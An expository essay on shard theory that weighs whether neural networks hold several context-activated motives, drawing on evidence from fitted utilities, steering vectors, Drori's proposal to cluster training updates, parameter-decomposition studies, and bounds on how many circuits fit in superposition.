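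P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The formula fitted larger models' choices better, and their preferences contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Critics doubt that answers to such questions reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the values language models express in surveys vary a good deal with the questions' format. Forced choices can also mislead. A model that always picks whichever option comes first will appear exactly undecided once the researcher averages over both orders.

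Even if the preferences are real and one utility function fits them perfectly, the model could still have separate motives. For example, it might have one circuit for saving people time and another for helping animals. At work it gives 2 points per hour saved and 1 per animal helped, but in a conversation about pets it gives 1 point per hour and 2 per animal. If one outcome saves 3 hours and another helps 4 animals, the model prefers the first at work, by 6 points to 4, and the second when talking about pets, by 8 to 3. A researcher who asks every question with the same bare prompt will never see the weights change, so one utility function will fit all the answers.

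Mazeika and colleagues also found that linear decoders could predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations. This evidence comes from inside the network, but it doesn't favour a single goal either. If one reading vector r₁ recovers the hours saved from the activation vector h, and another, r₂, recovers the animals helped, then (2r₁ + r₂)·h is the total utility at work. So a linear decoder can predict the total whenever linear decoders can predict the parts.

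The good fit is evidence against one kind of shard. Suppose the time circuit always gives 1 point per hour, while the animal circuit gives 2 points per animal but activates only when one of the options helps at least three animals.

| Choice | Animal circuit | Scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4 hours) or B (3 hours, 2 animals) | Off | 4 and 3 | A |
| B (3 hours, 2 animals) or C (3 animals) | On | 7 and 6 | B |
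| C (3 animals) or A (4 hours) | On | 6 and 4 | C |

The model's preferences form a cycle because the options themselves change how much weight it gives each motive. If cycles become rarer as models grow, larger models presumably have fewer motives that switch on and off like this, at least when they choose between short descriptions. The rest of the conversation may still change how much weight they give each motive.

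Researchers could test this by refitting the utilities in different contexts, or under the four steering conditions. If thrift and privacy are independent, the thrift vector should raise each outcome's utility according to how much money that outcome saves, and by the same amount whether or not the privacy vector is on. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so the researchers would first have to fix the scale using two outcomes that neither vector should affect.

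### Does steerable mean made of shards?

A model can be easy to steer without having shards. Suppose a robot has a planner and a single slot in its activations for the coordinates of its destination. An experimenter can send the robot to the dock, the crumbs or anywhere else in the flat by adding the right vector to the slot. But adding both the dock vector and the crumbs vector sends it to a third place, whose coordinates are the sum. This robot pursues one goal at a time and fails the four-condition test, even though each vector works on its own.

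Kwa is therefore right that people might steer motives that are not at all compositional, and the second cleaning robot, with its tangled code, is another example. Steering also works for the language a model writes in, which isn't a motive. If adding vectors works for so many features of a network, its success with a few motives is only slight evidence that the network consists of shards.

A failure to combine independently is just as hard to interpret. The vectors in these studies are averages over responses that an experimenter chose, and each may mix several of the network's own circuits. Two vectors could therefore interfere even if the underlying circuits operate independently.

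Success on all four conditions is better evidence, and Turner's definition needs only one suitable pair. Inventiveness and nervousness would qualify on Feng's numbers if they were motives, but it isn't clear that a model that writes nervously is trying to achieve anything. Owls and acacias are better candidates, but one vector sometimes switched on both. Turner's link between steering and shards remains a plausible conjecture until someone finds two vectors that change what a model pursues over a whole task and runs all four conditions with them.

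## Defining shards by a network's weights and training

Decoders and steering vectors both work on a network's activations, which vary with the input. Reward changes the weights during training, and they stay fixed afterward, so some researchers have looked for shards in the weights instead. A layer that turns one vector of width d into another has d² weights, so there is no obvious reason for Turner's cap of d shards to apply to them.

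### Loosely coupled circuits or one big circuit

Beren Millidge, who also worked on the Reward Bases model, suggested an early version of this idea in 2022. Millidge had found shards confusing, and guessed that they were loosely coupled subnetworks, each implementing a behaviour that reward had strengthened. Each subnetwork would become active to the extent that the current situation resembled those in which it had led to reward. The subnetworks would then compete over the output, perhaps through a softmax, the exponential rule that gave the baby a 73 per cent chance of going for the juice. Millidge was less sure how shards could form coalitions. Perhaps the early part of one circuit also feeds activity into another, so that the two tend to activate together.

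Networks don't have to work like this, as Millidge pointed out. A network might do most of its computation on the input side, with several circuits producing competing interpretations of the situation, and then take the action that fits. Or each reward might slightly adjust the whole network, so that no part of it has a behaviour of its own. In a loosely coupled cleaning robot, deleting the right weights would stop it from seeking crumbs without affecting how it drives to the dock, but this would be impossible if the robot had one big circuit.

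In 2022, the evidence on whether neural networks contain separate circuits was mixed. In the image model InceptionV1, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors, with so many connections that the network looked more like one big circuit. In language models, however, researchers had isolated several fairly separate circuits, such as one that continues repeated sequences. Hardly anyone had looked inside large networks trained by reinforcement learning.

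### Clustering the updates

In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025), Jacob Drori proposed a way to compute shards. He gave a concrete meaning to each part of the 2022 definition, a contextually activated computation downstream of similar reinforcement events, and admitted that his choices were somewhat arbitrary. He defined a contextually activated computation as a direction in parameter space, which has one dimension for every weight in the network. He defined a reinforcement event as an update, the list of changes Δθ that the training algorithm makes to the weights. Two events are similar if their updates belong to the same cluster.

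To find the clusters, Drori suggested training a sparse autoencoder on the updates instead of on activation vectors. Its encoder turns each update into a list of strengths z₁ to zₙ, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the update from them as

Δθ ≈ z₁·s₁ + z₂·s₂ + … + zₙ·sₙ

Each direction sᵢ is then a shard, and its cluster consists of the updates for which zᵢ isn't zero.

Suppose a robot has only four weights. Reaching the dock changes them by (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0), fetching crumbs changes them by (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1), and an episode with both changes them by (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). Ordinary clustering would have to give the mixed episode its own cluster or put it in one of the other two. The autoencoder can represent all three changes with only two directions, and the mixed episode belongs to both clusters.

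However, rewards for different things can produce similar updates. In the REINFORCE formula, the reward R is just a number, so the update doesn't record whether it came from a dock or crumbs. Turning left towards the dock and turning left towards crumbs may change many of the same weights, in which case the autoencoder could learn a direction for turning left. Conversely, the robot that represents crumbs on the left and crumbs on the right separately might receive very different updates for fetching crumbs from each side. Under the 2022 account, fetching crumbs from either side would count as one shard because both earned the same reward, but Drori's method might well find two.

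Drori listed three practical obstacles, one of which is storage. Each update contains one number for every weight in the network. The maze-solving network has 3.5 million weights, so 100,000 updates would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bytes per number. Drori suggested studying only a small part of the network, or training the autoencoder alongside the policy so that it needs only the latest updates.

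The autoencoder would also be enormous. With 1,000 directions for the maze-solving network, it would have about 7 billion weights, 2,000 times as many as the network. Restricting the directions to low-rank matrices makes the autoencoder much smaller. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is one, it is the product of two vectors and takes only 2,000 numbers to store.

The remaining worry is that a short list of directions may not be enough to rebuild an update. Standard autoencoders use around 100 directions at a time. Drori took some hope from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten language models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. Training on example answers left only 6 to 15 per cent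 unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning but froze the weights that had not changed the first time, they got almost exactly the same model.

But updates that change few weights can still point in many directions. If every update changed the same 700,000 weights of the maze-solving network, the updates could point in 700,000 independent directions. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the total change to most weight matrices over a whole training run had over 99 per cent of the highest possible rank. This doesn't rule out an autoencoder with low-rank directions, because thousands of low-rank updates can add up to a matrix of full rank. Researchers would have to examine individual updates to find out whether they are low-rank.

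Nobody seems to have tried Drori's proposal. The closest existing method is local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. L3D also learns directions in parameter space and can rebuild any gradient from a few of them. But the gradients come from comparing the network's outputs for two randomly chosen inputs, not from reward. In a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, L3D found one direction for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19 per cent. Moving the weights along a direction mainly changed the output for its feature.

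L3D is equally likely to find a direction or its opposite. This could cause trouble in training with reward, because punishing a move changes the weights in the opposite way from rewarding it. A standard sparse autoencoder can't give a direction a negative strength, so it would need one direction for strengthening a circuit and another for weakening it. Drori's definition would count these as two shards.

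### Splitting up the finished weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. It doesn't require a record of the updates. The robot with three motives in a plane shows how this can get around Turner's cap. A matrix W with two rows and three columns turns the strengths of the dock, crumb and stairs circuits into the layer's two numbers, and its columns are the directions u₁, u₂ and u₃. W is the sum of three matrices that each keep one column and have zeros elsewhere. The directions overlap because they share a plane, but the three matrices are perpendicular in parameter space because each uses its own two of the six weights. When only the dock circuit is active, deleting the other two matrices doesn't change the activation vector.

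*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method for finding such parts, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method looks for components that add up to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible in use on any input. In toy networks where the researchers already knew the correct components, the method largely recovered them. One of these networks computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function. But every component had as many parameters as the whole network, and the researchers had to guess beforehand how many components would be in use at once.

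Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) did this with much less computation in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each made of a reading vector r and a writing vector w. When the matrix receives an activation vector h, a piece contributes (r·h)·w to the output, just as the crumb circuit contributes b·v. A small additional network estimates each piece's importance for the current input on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the researchers multiply each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalise any change in the original network's output. Important pieces therefore stay on, while unimportant ones may be on, off or anything in between. A further penalty keeps the importance scores low.

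Braun and colleagues had split the output matrix of the 50-neuron network into about 100 components. Bushnaq and colleagues used this method to correct that result, finding that the whole matrix works as a single unit. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then extended the method to small transformers.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by Goodfire decomposed a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Besides deleting unimportant pieces at random, the team searched for the deletions that would do the most harm and trained the pieces to withstand them. They ended up with 9,972 working pieces, 13 times the model's width of 768, and the model needs about 205 of them for each token. But the pieces are spread across 24 matrices, an average of about 415 each, so the result doesn't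 show that a typical matrix has more circuits than Turner's cap would allow.

The model uses 2 per cent of the pieces at a time, which looks more like Millidge's loosely coupled circuits than like one big circuit, but the separation is far from clean. When unimportant pieces are deleted at random, the model predicts text only about as well as it did after 27 per cent of its training. When the search for harmful deletions runs for 160 steps, the model's predictions change drastically, with a divergence of 25 from the original predictions, compared with 67 for a model with all its weight matrices set to zero.

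Editing the pieces tests more directly whether they have separate functions. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an experiment on the same model that changed a single number, the strength of a piece labelled as responding to German. Training that number on about four German tokens reduced the model's predictions of German text to chance and did little harm to its English. The model could also still predict French and Spanish, although the researcher had forgotten to protect them. Its predictions of Italian got worse, and closer inspection showed that the piece didn't respond only to German.

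Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) saved computation in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by looking only for the pieces that matter for chosen inputs. In a 12-layer transformer, they found pieces specific to the Python lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". When they swapped the writing vectors of two such pieces but kept the reading vectors in place, the model gave each line the other's ending, and its predictions for most other text barely changed. A similar swap in the cleaning robot would make it head for the dock whenever it saw crumbs.

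It isn't clear that any of this works in large models. In its announcement, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) released as a narration, Goodfire called the approach more or less ready to be applied to models people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested it on one matrix from each of two larger models, with 2 and 8 billion weights. For each piece, a language model was shown four texts that activated it and one that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20 and 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. With Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each piece to a feature in the activations, the scores were 62 and 57 per cent. So the general idea may well work at this scale, but Goodfire's 2026 method apparently needs changes.

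### How many circuits fit in one network?

If shards are circuits in the weights, the network has to run them as well as store their directions, and running them takes many more neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a network of width D can imitate certain sparse logical circuits of width about D^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 262,000 for a network of width 4,096. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The number of features they can represent, by contrast, grows exponentially with n.

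Logical operations on single features are a poor model of shards, which might each need several neurons in several layers. *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) therefore considered how many small neural networks fit inside a large one, and concluded that the answer depends on their total number of weights rather than neurons. Some of its mathematics was wrong, because errors grew too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), which Linda Linsefors co-wrote, gives a corrected construction. If the large network has width D, each small circuit has width d, and at most z circuits are active at once, the number of circuits T has to satisfy roughly

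T · log T < D² / (z² · d²)

The construction copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network. Any two circuits share at most one of the copies of a given neuron, so with ten copies, one active circuit can disturb another's reading by at most a tenth of its own signal.

Inactive circuits make running circuits in superposition much harder than storing directions in superposition. An inactive direction adds nothing to the activation vector, but an inactive circuit's weights are still in the network. Signals from active circuits leak into the inactive ones, pass through their weights, and return to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. The construction limits this noise by assuming that inactive circuits don't respond to small disturbances, which a ReLU makes possible.

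The table applies the formula to circuits that are eight neurons wide, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors. The third column gives the number of circuits that would fit if each had its own neurons.

| Width of the network | Circuits active at once | Circuits with their own neurons | Circuits in superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2 | 512 | about 7,400 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 512 | about 2,100 |
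| 4,096 | 10 | 512 | about 430 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 1,024 | about 26,000 |
| 8,192 | 4 | 1,024 | about 7,400 |
| 8,192 | 10 | 1,024 | about 1,400 |

By comparison, a layer of width 4,096 could in principle store eight million directions and recover any 32 that are active together. If ten circuits must run at once, giving each circuit its own neurons would work better in a network of this width. A person driving to see their parents may have more than ten active motives, including mild ones.

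These estimates may be optimistic. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with a network whose weights a researcher wrote by hand, and finds that it works when T·(d/D)² is below 0.004. At that limit, a network must be over 250 times as wide as each circuit for superposition to fit more circuits than separate neurons would. The researcher's networks were too small to have much room for superposition.

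It's also unclear whether trained networks do anything similar. Linsefors expects each circuit to use only a small share of the neurons, because every connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. In her preliminary experiments, toy networks learned sparse connections only when she added noise to their inputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in another toy model, although most theoretical constructions rely on sparse weights.

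The number of shards this allows depends on their size. Eight neurons per layer may be enough for a reflex like grabbing juice, but probably not for a motive that involves planning. If each circuit is 100 neurons wide and four are active at once, a network of width 4,096 has room for about 40 circuits with their own neurons, and superposition doesn't raise that number. However, the shards in Pope and Turner's account all use the same world model and planner, so each might need only a small circuit of its own. The formula assumes separate circuits. Sharing parts saves neurons, but the errors of similar circuits can add up instead of cancelling out.

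### Weights, motives and history

Neither approach requires a shard to be motivational. The pieces that researchers have found in language models respond to things like German text or indentation in web code, and these pieces are not motives. Drori's method considers only what changed during reinforcement learning, but learning to fetch crumbs also strengthens the circuits that recognise crumbs, so the method still doesn't separate motives from perceptions.

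Drori's method could also miss real motives. A language model learns a great deal from predicting text before it receives any reward, and a motive learned then would not appear in the updates if reward never changed it. If reinforcement learning only amplifies an existing circuit, as many researchers expect, the update might point along that circuit. But if reinforcement learning attaches the circuit to a new trigger, the update would contain only the new connection.

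Parameter decomposition comes closer to Turner's requirement of independent activation. Bushnaq and colleagues want unimportant pieces to be removable in any combination, not just all together. Suppose the dock circuit pulls the robot left and the crumb circuit pulls it equally hard right. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one makes the robot turn. A test that deleted all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once could miss both circuits, but a test that also deleted them in other combinations would count both as important.

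Still, the strict test deletes only pieces that the network doesn't need at the moment, so it doesn't show whether the robot would still head for the dock if the crumb circuit were deleted while the crumb and dock circuits were both active. Restoring a piece to full strength doesn't switch on a motive, because the piece contributes nothing unless the activations match its reading vector. Researchers could instead delete pieces to switch motives off and add steering vectors to switch them on. This would suit the maze-solving network, in which Turner's team could remove the pull of the cheese but not that of the corner.

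Parameter decomposition has trouble separating some circuits. According to a comment in the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, these include circuits that are active on every token and circuits that are always active at the same times. Two circuits that always switch on and off together also wouldn't count as separate shards under Turner's definition, at least if "can activate independently" refers to situations the policy actually encounters.

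The two approaches differ most in whether they need a training history. Drori's method needs the updates, so it doesn't work on a copy of the robot's weights without the training record. The copy might still satisfy the 2022 wording, since its habits came from the same rewards, but a hand-written policy would not. The network in *Rotations in Superposition* contains many circuits that respond to different inputs, but it has no training history. Parameter decomposition works without a training history, and Braun and colleagues applied it to a hand-coded network.

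If a programmer gave one robot exactly the weights that another robot had learned, both robots would have the same shards under Turner's 2024 definition. That seems right if the purpose is to predict what the robots will do. Training history would not be part of the definition, but it could help researchers find shards because it records which weights changed together.
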